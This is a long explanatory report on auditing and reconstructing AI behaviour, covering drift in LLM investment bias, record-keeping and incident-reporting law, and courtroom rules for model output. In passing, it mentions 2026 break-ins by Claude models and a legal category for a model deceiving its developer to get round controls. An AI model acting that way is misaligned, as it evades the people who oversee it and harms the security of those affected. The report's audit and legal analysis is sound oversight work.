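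Each model read a startup's pitch and a founder's profile, then decided whether to invest and how much. The founder's name suggested a gender and one of six origins. The profile also named either an elite university (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or a less prestigious one in the same country (Utah, Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology). A model judged each of the 216 combinations 25 times, for 5,400 calls per run. The study made 248,400 calls over 13 months, including 194,400 in the October round, when six models each judged six pitches.

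Facchini measured how much more money the models gave to founders from elite universities, and reported this elite premium as Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the amounts. In 2025, for example, Mistral's model gave elite founders about €24,000 more on average. The standard deviation was about €106,000, so d was 0.23. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect.

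By the second round, only one of the four original models was still available in the same way. Google and Mistral had retired theirs, and Together AI, which hosts other companies' models, had withdrawn DeepSeek's from the service Facchini used. An auditor with enough hardware could still have run the DeepSeek and Mistral models, because both companies had published the weights, but outsiders could no longer run Google's.

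The remaining model was a dated version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Facchini sent it prompts that matched the 2025 prompts byte for byte, and its elite premium was 0.37, down from 0.47. In 2025, it had also favoured founders with French names over those with White American names (d = 0.30), but a year later this preference had vanished. The penalty for attending a Chinese university had shrunk by 60%, and the penalty for attending a British one by 79%. When Facchini repeated the test five weeks later, the elite premium was 0.38, almost the same as in September.

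These changes are less certain than 5,400 calls per run might suggest, because the audit used only 36 names and answers about the same name tend to be similar. After Facchini adjusted for this and for testing nine effects at once, none of the individual changes was statistically significant. A joint test of all nine did find a difference, with a result that would occur about one time in 200 if nothing had changed.

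Facchini's records also limit what the study can show about the cause. In 2025, the software didn't save the model name that the provider returned with each answer. Billing records later helped confirm which models Google, Mistral and DeepSeek had supplied, but OpenAI's usage history no longer went back far enough. The only evidence that GPT-4.1 gave the 2025 answers is the code that requested it.

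#### Two kinds of drift

In what Facchini calls "version drift", the provider keeps the same model but serves it differently, for example with new safety filters or default settings. Anthropic did this in July 2026, when it redeployed Claude Fable 5 with the same weights and a new safety filter. In "product drift", the provider removes or replaces the model. For example, on October 8, 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, while keeping the old name available. The GPT-4.1 results fit version drift, but Facchini can't rule out that OpenAI silently substituted another model.

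When a provider replaces a model, customers may assume the old model's audit still applies to the new one. Facchini compared each original model with the one its provider offered a year later.

| Provider | Original model, September 2025 | Successor, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | €16,950 more for elite founders (d = 0.47) | €24,987 (d = 0.34) |
| Google | €32,141 (d = 0.42) | €21,051 (d = 0.41) |
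| DeepSeek | €31,421 (d = 0.24) | €75,055 (d = 0.77) |
| Mistral | €24,084 (d = 0.23) | €19,691 (d = 0.51) |

Mistral's d more than doubled although the gap in euros shrank, because the new model's investments varied much less (the standard deviation was €39,000) and the gap was larger relative to that variation. An auditor who reported only d and one who reported only the gap in euros would have disagreed about whether the bias had grown.

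DeepSeek's bias changed form. The average gap in investment among founders who received funding fell from €30,435 to €9,403, but the gap in the share of founders who received any funding rose from 7 to 33 percentage points. A regulator who checked only the size of the investments would have concluded that the bias had shrunk by more than two thirds.

The DeepSeek result is the only change in the elite premium that remained significant after the study's strictest correction for multiple tests. But it comes from measurements a year apart, so Facchini can't separate the new model's effect from other changes during that year. Only the OpenAI comparison included a same-day test of both models.

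#### Does the bias outlast the evidence?

Facchini uses these results to develop a theory of "evidence anchoring". If a bias comes from training data that many models share, the whole class of models has it, and it should persist when a company replaces one of them with another. An audit measures one model on one date, so its figures can go out of date while the bias remains. The problem is worst when the organisation that uses the model doesn't control it. An organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own servers decides when that model changes, and therefore when it needs a new audit.

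Within the study, there is strong evidence that the elite premium persists. It was positive in all 16 runs on the original pitch, with d ranging from 0.17 to 0.88. The October round added pitches from five other industries, including finance and health technology. The premium was positive in 35 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch, and statistically significant in 33. All three exceptions came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

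That doesn't establish that biases in general persist. Facchini chose the elite premium because the study needed a bias that was large and present in every model. GPT-4.1's preference for French names disappeared, which suggests that less widespread biases may be less durable. The six pitches all belong to one task, and the results might not carry over to hiring or medical advice. Facchini developed the theory after seeing the first two rounds of data, so only the October test of different pitches had a prediction fixed in advance. Facchini doesn't claim that the premium is unfair, since a degree might be relevant to an investor.

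A year after the GPT-4.1 audit, the model still favoured founders from elite universities. The audit's estimate of 0.47 was probably too high by then, although Facchini's tests ruled out a change in the elite premium as large as 0.20. A claim about the direction of a bias can therefore remain accurate for longer than a precise claim about its size.

Two newer models changed more in five weeks than GPT-4.1 had in a year. Claude Fable 5.1's elite premium rose from 0.71 to 0.88, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 0.34 to 0.17. But GPT-5.6 Sol's premium had also moved from 0.27 to 0.42 between the two halves of a single run, so it may simply be unstable. Facchini repeated the test only once on each model and can't say how much of Claude's rise was noise. To recognise drift, an auditor first has to run the same test several times close together and see how much the results normally vary.

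### Keeping an audit current

The easiest remedy is to put a date, an exact model name and the test conditions on every audit. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) does part of this by giving an assessment window of February 16 to March 16 for its work with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A statement about what an auditor observed in that window can't go out of date, but a customer can't tell from the date alone whether today's model still behaves the same way.

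Facchini therefore wants every response to carry the requested model name, the name of the model that answered, and a fingerprint of the server configuration. Such a record could have revealed Google's switch to Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Google announced in a changelog but not in the responses. It might not reveal version drift, since Claude Fable 5.1's responses carried the same model name in September and October although its elite premium had risen. The provider also writes the record, so a customer who suspects the provider of substituting a cheaper model needs independent evidence.

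Another remedy is to repeat the audit whenever the model changes. New York City instead accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year. A fixed term is simple to administer, but a year may be far too long if the provider replaces the model after a month. Facchini suggests treating a retirement notice, a redirect or a changed fingerprint as the signal for a new audit.

This works only if customers find out about the change in time. Facchini examined the public policies and contracts of the five providers and Together AI. OpenAI and Mistral each had a policy of giving six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, but gave three months for the models in the study. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason in this case. None of the contracts guaranteed that a particular model would stay the same. Private contracts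 with large customers may be stronger.

Providers don't usually announce the dates of small serving changes, so customers also need to run a fixed set of test prompts regularly. This is practical for a simple task. Claude's October run on the original pitch took a little over an hour. As with prompts, adding new names would be more useful than asking about the same 36 more often. An audit that depends on months of interviews is harder to repeat, but the auditor could rerun its automated tests and return to the interviews if the results changed.

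Facchini also proposes auditing a provider's successive models as a group. This could show whether a bias keeps returning, which separate certificates might obscure. But the DeepSeek results show that it would be a poor way to predict the size of the bias in the next model.

Preserving old models helps with questions about the past. If Google had kept Gemini 2.0 Flash available to auditors, Facchini could have tested it on the same day as its successor and separated the effect of changing models from the effect of a year passing. Anthropic has promised to keep its models' weights for as long as the company exists. An auditor would also need permission to use those weights and access to the old safety filters, default settings and server software.

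## What records does the law expect companies to keep?

On December 3, 2026, US Attorney General Todd Blanche sent a memorandum instructing federal prosecutors to ask whether the records of a company that develops or uses AI "permit a reliable account" of what its people and its AI systems did. The memorandum doesn't require anyone to keep records. Some European and US state laws do, but they mostly protect evidence of what happened and do little to keep the system available to run again.

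### The Justice Department's question

Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*, gives the example of an agent that reprices a supplier contract, emails the supplier and books the order overnight on its own. If prosecutors later investigate the deal, they will want to know what instructions the agent had, what warnings people gave, what decisions people made, and what the agent did. The memorandum's sample questions include whether independent personnel can reconstruct an agent's actions across several systems and outside companies, and whether the company can preserve evidence once an investigation begins.

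These questions call for attestation. Rerunning the agent might show that it often reprices contracts this way, but it wouldn't show what an employee told it to do that night.

The DOJ memorandum "creates no new legal obligations" and doesn't require any particular testing method or record-keeping procedure, according to *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026). But it adds to the guidance prosecutors already use to judge a company's compliance programme, and their judgement can affect whether they bring charges. Keeping poor records doesn't alone break the law, but it makes it harder for a company to persuade prosecutors that its controls worked.

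Poor controls don't usually prove criminal intent, though Robinson notes exceptions such as the Bank Secrecy Act. Prosecutors may give a company credit for a sensible programme that failed to prevent misconduct, especially if the company detected the problem early enough to fix and report it.

The guidance applies well beyond AI laboratories. It uses the term "Super Intelligence", as a September executive order directs, but Robinson points out that the underlying legal definition covers many ordinary business tools. In the announcement from the Department of Justice (2026), Stephen Weiss, co-chair of the department's task force on the subject, also encouraged companies to welcome independent testing.

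The memorandum specifically addresses zero data retention, under which a model's provider doesn't store a customer's prompts and outputs after processing them, with exceptions that vary by provider. Prosecutors are to consider whether choosing it was reasonable given the risks of how the company used the model, and whether the company kept other evidence.

A law firm that uses a model to summarise confidential documents has a good reason to choose zero retention. A bank whose agent moves customers' money has a weaker reason, unless it logs the agent's inputs and actions itself. Even then, no one outside the bank has a copy of the record, so an investigator has to rely on the bank's claim that its log is complete.

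### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires logging for "high-risk" systems. These include systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and safety components of products, such as medical devices, that are covered by the laws listed in Annex I.

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use. For most systems, the article doesn't list what each entry must contain. A hiring tool could record that it rejected an applicant at 10:14 on March 2 without recording the full text the model received, the version of the weights or the random seed. That log might be adequate, depending on the tool's purpose, but nobody could use it to replay the decision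 exactly.

Article 12 is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. The log must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the results. An investigator can use these records to check whether a match was wrong. But Article 12 doesn't require the log to include inputs that produced no match, so the investigator may not be able to tell how often the system missed someone on the list.

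Articles 19 and 26 require both the provider of a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose. That period must be at least six months unless another law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. Six months would have been too short for the January break-in that Anthropic discovered in August. Article 18 requires providers to keep a system's technical documentation for ten years, so a regulator may be able to read how the system was supposed to work long after its logs have been deleted.

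#### Reporting an incident without spoiling the evidence

Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the authorities. The normal deadline is 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the system's user becomes aware of the incident. The deadline is 10 days if someone has died and two days for a widespread infringement. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance* explains that the two-day deadline also applies to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider can send an incomplete report and finish it later.

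The provider must then investigate. The European Commission's *Article 73* contains the most important rule for reproduction. Before informing the authorities, the provider must not carry out any investigation that alters the system in a way that may affect a later evaluation of the causes.

Suppose a company learns that its hiring tool has been rejecting qualified applicants over 60. Logging protects attestation because the log may show whom the tool rejected and when. To find out whether age caused the rejections, an investigator needs to submit the same applications with only the ages changed and see whether the results differ. If engineers have already retrained the tool, the experiment tests the retrained version, which is why the rule against alteration matters for reproduction.

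This protection is limited because Article 73 requires the provider to tell the authorities before altering the system, but not to wait for permission or keep a copy. The rule refers to investigations that alter the system, so it is less clear whether it covers an emergency repair or a routine update made for other reasons. If the hiring tool relies on another company's model, that company might replace the model in the meantime. A provider can avoid much of this trouble by copying the whole system, including the harness and settings, before repairing it, although it may need the model supplier's help.

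#### Which duties have started

The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since July 27, 2026, postponed many duties for high-risk systems. The logging duty now starts on December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on August 2, 2028 for the products in Annex I. The text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) doesn't amend Articles 12, 19 or 26, but it allows the European Commission to limit logging and several other duties for some products if existing product law provides equivalent or better protection. The Commission has until August 2, 2027 to specify which ones.

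The start date for incident reporting is less clear. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives it as August 2, 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, so it does not include Article 73, which is in Chapter IX. But section 1 contains the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk. Until those rules apply, it is doubtful that any provider has to file an Article 73 report, even though the article is formally in force.

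Article 55 separately requires the companies behind the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office (European Commission, 2025, draft guidance on Article 73). That duty has applied since August 2025. The voluntary Code of Practice for these companies sets reporting deadlines of two to 15 days, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and a minimum of five years for keeping the information they gather about an incident.

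### When missing evidence counts against a company

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive gives companies another reason to keep records. It covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and treats software, including AI, as a product. Each member state must write the directive into its own law.

Suppose AI software in an insulin pump gives a patient a dangerous dose. Under Article 9 of the directive, if the patient presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it has. Disclosure is limited to what is necessary and proportionate, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the pump was defective. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption.

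The patient still has to prove the injury. They also have to prove that the defect caused it, unless another presumption applies. The court must presume that it did if the pump was defective and the injury is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the patient faces excessive difficulty proving them, particularly because of technical complexity, but shows that they are likely. According to the directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, people suing over an AI system don't have to explain how its particular characteristics make their case harder to prove.

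The disclosure rule covers only evidence at the manufacturer's disposal, so a manufacturer that routinely deleted its logs before anyone complained could argue that it has nothing to disclose. The directive partly closes this gap by also presuming that a product is defective if it breaks mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. According to the recitals, this includes a product that lacks the means to log its operation when the law requires logging. For an AI insulin pump, the AI Act's logging duty doesn't start until August 2028, so until then a patient would need to rely on a requirement in some other law.

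The directive generally allows claims for up to ten years after a product goes on the market, and for up to 25 years when an injury is slow to appear. A manufacturer that keeps its logs for only six months may therefore have to defend a claim without the records that could have shown it was not liable.

It isn't clear how far any of this helps someone who followed a chatbot's bad advice. The recitals exclude mere information from the definition of a product, and a chatbot is software whose output is information.

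### California and New York

California's SB 53, which has applied since January 1, 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

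The definition is narrow and has four categories. The first is theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury, and the second is loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by thresholds such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. On the published facts, the 2026 break-ins by Claude models appear to fall outside all four categories, because they caused no reported injuries or damage on that scale and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment.

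An incident report under SB 53 can be brief. The state's form must ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The law doesn't require a transcript. It does require developers that redact their published safety documents to keep the unredacted information for five years, which could help a later investigator check what a company knew.

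New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires large developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have required developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for others to replicate the procedure, and to keep those records for as long as the model was in use plus five years. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after negotiating amendments that replaced much of its text with provisions modelled on California's.

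| Rule | Start date | What it mainly preserves |
|---|---|---|
| EU incident reports for the most powerful general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | An account of the incident |
| California's SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | A short account of the incident, and unredacted safety documents |
| AI Act, Article 73 | August 2, 2026, but probably without practical effect until the high-risk rules apply | An account of the incident, and briefly the system itself |
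| Product Liability Directive | Products placed on the market after December 9, 2026 | Whatever evidence the manufacturer has kept |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | An account of the incident |
| AI Act logging | December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 | A record of the system's operation |

### The fight over ChatGPT's logs

A company that keeps more records also stores more of its users' private information. *The New York Times v. OpenAI* became the best-known dispute over this problem. The newspaper sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, and its complaint included examples of ChatGPT reproducing its articles almost word for word. OpenAI replied that the Times had made tens of thousands of attempts to get these "highly anomalous results".

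Examples picked from that many attempts would show little about how often ordinary users got such text. The best evidence was the record of what those users typed and received, most of which only OpenAI had.

Some of this evidence was disappearing, because OpenAI normally erased a chat within 30 days after a user deleted it. The news organisations argued that people who used ChatGPT to get round a paywall might be more likely than others to delete their chats. If so, a sample of the surviving chats would understate how common the behaviour was. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete.

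OpenAI objected that the order broke its promises to hundreds of millions of users, might conflict with privacy laws and would take substantial engineering work. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. The order didn't affect business customers with zero data retention, since OpenAI had no stored logs of their requests to preserve. The general duty to keep new logs ended on September 26, 2025, under a court-approved agreement between the two sides. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved under the order.

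The other dispute was over how many logs to hand over. The news organisations wanted 120 million conversations, and OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million. After the news organisations accepted the smaller number, OpenAI proposed to search the sample and produce only the relevant conversations. In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that more than 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the case. Wang refused to reconsider in December, and Stein upheld the decision on January 5, 2026. The judges thought that removing identifying details and restricting access by court order protected users enough. They also accepted that conversations without any of the plaintiffs' text could be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence.

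The irrelevant conversations are also useful for calculating how often ChatGPT reproduces articles. If it did so in one conversation in a million, a random sample of 20 million would contain about 20 cases. Even if 99.99% of the conversations are irrelevant, as OpenAI says, almost 2,000 could be relevant. A keyword search might find most of these, but it could miss passages that ChatGPT had slightly reworded, and the other side couldn't check how many it missed.

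Removing personal details also makes a conversation less useful for a re-run, because it no longer contains the exact input the model received. A conversation with names and places cut out still works well for counting copied articles.

OpenAI's privacy concerns were more than a litigation tactic. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) reports that The Washington Post found chatbot conversations cited in 12 public court cases over two years. In one, a teenager sued several social media companies over harm to his mental health, and the companies' lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history. OpenAI also disclosed data from more than 80 accounts to governments and police in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier. Chatbot conversations generally lack the legal protection given to conversations with a doctor or lawyer.

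A sensible policy would therefore depend on how the AI is used. Companies need to keep detailed logs for years when an agent can transfer money or delete a database, but someone who asks a chatbot about their marriage has a strong claim to have the conversation deleted. The memorandum leaves open how prosecutors will treat companies that limited their records to follow privacy laws, and Robinson suggests watching what prosecutors do in practice.

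### No general duty to keep the old model

None of the EU or state provisions described here requires a company to keep an old model version available to run. A company can keep the logs the AI Act requires after deleting the model that produced them, and Article 73 restricts changes only until the provider informs the authorities. Article 92 lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, but that is of little use if the company has deleted the weights of the version in question.

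In US federal courts, a company that reasonably expects to be sued must take reasonable steps to preserve electronic information relevant to the suit, which could include a model's weights. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can act if information is lost because the company didn't take those steps and it can't be restored or replaced. The harshest penalties, such as telling the jury to assume that the information was unfavourable to the company, require proof that the company meant to deprive the other side of it. A company that retired a model on its normal schedule, before anyone complained, would probably face no penalty.

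Outside litigation, preservation depends largely on companies' own promises. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models and of those it uses significantly inside the company. The promise doesn't cover every experimental version or give outsiders any right to run the models.

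## When does a court accept a model's output as evidence?

A company that has kept its records may still have to persuade a judge to let a jury see them. What it must prove depends on why it is offering the output.

A party may offer a model's output just to prove that the model produced it, as the patient in the heart-medicine example does with the chatbot's reply. For this purpose, it doesn't matter that the advice was wrong. A party may instead offer an output as a correct answer, as when a lawyer relies on a program's calculation that a client lost $949,000. The lawyer then has to show both that the program produced the figure and that there is good reason to believe it.

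In evidence law, authentication means showing that an item is what the party offering it says it is. Reliability means showing that the method behind a result consistently gives correct results. The patient's transcript needs authentication, and the lawyer's figure needs both. Authenticating a transcript supports an occurrence claim. Reliability is closer to a rate claim, but the relevant rate is how often the method is right. Getting the same answer repeatedly doesn't establish that rate, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

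### Five US rules

The Federal Rules of Evidence, which govern trials in US federal courts, deal with the two questions separately.

| Rule | What it requires or allows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 901(a) | The proponent must offer enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the item is what the proponent claims | The patient testifies to having taken the screenshot during the conversation |
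| 901(b)(9) | The proponent can do this by describing a system and showing that it produces an accurate result | An engineer explains how the company's servers log each reply |
| 902(13) | A qualified person's written certificate can replace live testimony about a record that such a system generated | The engineer signs a certificate and stays at home |
| 902(14) | A certificate can authenticate data copied from a device or file, usually by matching hash fingerprints | A technician certifies that a copy of the patient's phone data matches the original |
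| 702 | An expert's opinion must help the jury, rest on sufficient facts, and apply reliable methods reliably | An accountant explains how she calculated a client's loss |

The screenshot meets Rule 901(a) if a reasonable jury could find it genuine, even if the judge doubts that it is. The company can still tell the jury that the patient forged it. Under Rule 702, the judge must find it more likely than not that the expert's opinion meets all of the rule's requirements.

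A certificate under Rule 902(14) can show that a copy matches the original log but, like a hash chain, it can't show that the original log was true. Rule 902(13) is easier to misread, because "an accurate result" can mean either that a server log recorded the model's reply correctly or that the calculation of a loss is correct. An engineer who certifies that the log is accurate has vouched only for the recording and may not know whether the calculation in the reply is correct.

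### Three answers from Copilot

*Matter of Weber*, an October 2024 decision by a New York Surrogate's Court, shows the risk of an expert relying on a chatbot's answer. A beneficiary of a family trust argued that the trustee should have sold the trust's property on Cat Island in the Bahamas years earlier and invested the money. The beneficiary's expert, Charles Ranson, calculated what the delay had cost and used Microsoft's Copilot chatbot to cross-check the figures.

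At trial, Ranson could not recall what he had typed into Copilot, name the sources it had used, or explain how it reached its answers. He insisted that experts in his field generally accepted such tools, but he couldn't name a publication that supported this. This matters because New York courts apply the Frye test instead of Rule 702, and the Frye test requires a method to be generally accepted among specialists.

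The judge, Jonathan Schopf, then used court computers to ask Copilot what $250,000 invested in Vanguard's Balanced Index Fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth on January 31, 2021. The answer was $949,070.97 on one computer, $948,209.63 on another, and slightly more than $951,000 on a third. Schopf acknowledged that the differences were small but wrote that "the fact there are variations at all" cast doubt on Copilot's reliability as a source of evidence. He also asked Copilot whether its calculations were reliable enough for court, and its answer was that experts should verify them.

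Schopf had other reasons for rejecting the damages claim. He also held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before they introduce it, and that such evidence should go through a Frye hearing first. Other New York courts don't have to follow a trial-level decision like this one.

The argument about variation is weaker than it looks. The question has one right answer, so at least two of the three replies were wrong, but all three were within about 0.3% of each other. An error that small would rarely change the outcome of a lawsuit. Random sampling or different search results could have caused it even if the underlying method was sound.

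All three of Copilot's figures were about $120,000 too high, an error much larger than the differences between them. Compounding the fund's annual returns, with dividends reinvested, gives roughly $830,000. Comparing the replies with each other could not detect this error, and if the three computers had agreed to the cent, the judge would have found nothing wrong. Calculating the figure in a spreadsheet from the fund's published returns would have been a better test than any number of re-runs.

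The judge's three runs also didn't reproduce Ranson's work, because nobody knew his prompts and Copilot might have changed since he used it. The record contained no evidence about Copilot's reliability, in general or for this task, which was a stronger reason to distrust the cross-check and would apply even if Copilot's answers never varied.

CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* describes a similar problem in a lawsuit over millions of dollars, where another expert had prepared his report with ChatGPT's help. An expert who keeps the prompts, which Ranson did not do, should expect opposing lawyers to ask about them.

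Saved prompts can show whether an expert asked an open question or told the chatbot which conclusion to support. They are good evidence of how the expert worked, but someone still has to check the conclusion. Experts also have an incentive to delete everything, because that gives the other side less to quote. A court could reduce this incentive by treating missing prompts as a reason to exclude the chatbot's answer.

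So (2026) reports that a UK judge has instructed expert witnesses to be transparent about their use of AI, following a recommendation by the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil courts in England and Wales. But if experts only have to disclose that they used AI, and don't have to keep their prompts, the other side will often be unable to check how the output was produced, as the *Weber* court was.

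### A rule for answers without an expert

Rule 702 clearly applies when an expert relies on AI, but it is less clear what happens when no expert testifies. Judge Jesse Furman chairs the federal committee that drafts changes to the evidence rules. His *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) gives the example of a witness who "pressed the button" on a facial recognition program and has no idea how it works. A party might also try to introduce the program's output with only a Rule 902(13) certificate.

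In response, the committee drafted a new Rule 707. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026) quotes the first version, which covered "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert. Such evidence would have to meet the requirements of Rule 702 if the same conclusion would count as expert testimony when a person gave it. The draft exempted the output of "simple scientific instruments."

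In June 2025, the committee that supervises Furman's committee voted to publish the draft rule, and only the Justice Department voted against it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule* (2025). The judiciary published the draft in August and took comments until February 16, 2026. It received more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026).

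Many commenters thought "machine-generated" was far too broad. Washington Legal Foundation's *Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) agreed and called the exemption for simple instruments unclear. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, proposed "computer-generated conclusions" instead, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. That phrase would distinguish a program's opinion about who is in a photograph from the photograph itself.

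Other critics feared that the rule would encourage parties to replace experts, who have to answer questions, with software. Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this". Roth seems right about this, because Rule 707 would add a requirement where none clearly exists. But a party might still use the rule as a guide to getting AI evidence admitted without an expert.

Commenters also disagreed about timing. A few wanted the committee to wait because they saw no problem yet. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, thought AI evidence was already reaching courts without experts, especially in criminal cases.

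#### What the redraft would have judges check

In May 2026, the committee decided not to advance the rule and rewrote it. The redraft would cover "artificial intelligence" instead of machine-generated evidence and would require advance notice to the other side. The party offering the output would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances, the judge could accept other proof, such as validation tests that indicate a low error rate.

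The draft note to judges separates authentication from reliability more plainly than the current rules do. It warns that self-authentication under Rule 902(13) "does not assure reliability". Under the note, a judge should usually consider whether developers have validated the system in circumstances like those of the case, whether independent evaluators have tested it, and whether the opponent can get access to it. The note also tells judges to review what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether the output "can be reproduced or audited".

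The note doesn't explain what counts as reproducing an output. If judges expected exact replay, almost every answer from a hosted chatbot would fall short, including the correct ones. If they expected a similar answer most of the time, Copilot would have done well in *Weber*. Re-running a system is more useful when the right answers are known, because the judge can then learn how often the system is wrong.

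Whether an error rate is low enough depends on how the system was used. Suppose a facial recognition program wrongly matches two different people once in every 10,000 comparisons. That may be good enough to check a traveller against one passport photo. But if police compare a suspect's picture with a million faces, they should expect about 100 false matches. A validation study of passport checks would be little help in judging whether a match from the police search was the right person, and repeating the search would probably return the same false matches.

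#### The October meeting

The committee met again in Boston on October 15, 2026. It had asked experts on AI and law for advice, partly to decide whether it needed a rule at all. Before the meeting, Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ) had urged it to consider what happens after a judge admits AI evidence. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* asks whether the other side can test such evidence properly at trial without an expert to cross-examine.

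The October meeting appears to have ended without a vote to advance the rule. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's work on AI rules. Even in May, the rule was more than three years from taking effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). Unless a new rule takes effect, judges will have to use the existing rules to decide whether to admit a model's output.

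#### Treating a chatbot as a witness who isn't there

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, proposes instead to extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, with exceptions for those that deserve to be admitted. Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom that someone offers to prove that what it asserts is true. As Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) summarises his argument, no evidence rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. If a neighbour had told the officer the same thing, the rule against hearsay would usually keep it out.

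This approach fits both uses of an output. The patient offers "double your dose" to prove that the chatbot wrote it, not that doubling the dose was a good idea, so the hearsay rule would not exclude it. The lawyer who offers $949,000 as the correct loss would need an exception to the rule.

Furman's committee thought the hearsay rule a poor fit for AI output because the rule's remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Lawyers can put new questions to a chatbot, but its answers may depend heavily on the wording, as Anthropic found when it questioned copies of Mythos 5. Many exceptions to the hearsay rule also rest on ideas about when people tell the truth. For example, courts have long admitted what a person says about a sudden shock, on the theory that the person had no time to invent a lie. It is hard to find a similar reason to trust a language model's statements,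 so admission would depend largely on how courts adapted the exceptions.

### When someone says the transcript is fake

The committee is keeping a working draft of Rule 901(c) in reserve to address forged evidence, which Rule 707 would not cover. Under this draft, a party who claims that generative AI fabricated an item would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The party offering the item would then have to persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. Eyewitness testimony would not ordinarily be enough for this, because an honest witness can mistake a good fake for the real thing.

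The committee hasn't proposed the draft for adoption because courts have reported few such disputes. In a survey of federal judges, 15 of 931 respondents had seen a party challenge a photograph, video or recording as a deepfake. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, points out that the survey counts only fakes that somebody questioned. In one Texas case, an informant's fabricated recording led to an indictment, though nobody has established that AI produced it. The committee learned of the case because one judge mentioned it in a survey response.

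The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, has suggested eight facts that could support a challenge, including inconsistent timestamps, a missing original file and gaps in the record of who held it. By Brinsa's count, at most two of the eight concern anything a person could see or hear in the item itself. Most of a dispute would therefore depend on records, which would give the party with the better records an advantage.

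The draft covers text, so it could apply to a disputed chatbot conversation, but it covers only fabrication by generative AI. A false transcript written with a chatbot would come under the new rule, but a screenshot of the same words typed into a web page would face only the low bar of Rule 901(a). The distinction makes little sense for chat transcripts, which were easy to forge long before generative AI.

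A company that challenged a user's transcript could usually search its own logs for the conversation. If the log was missing, neither 20 clean re-runs nor a general demonstration that screenshots are easy to fake should be enough to trigger an inquiry into forgery. In 2019, a federal appeals court upheld a judge's decision to exclude a demonstration of how to fake a text message, because the defence had not connected it to the messages in the case.

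### How the legal claim decides the evidence

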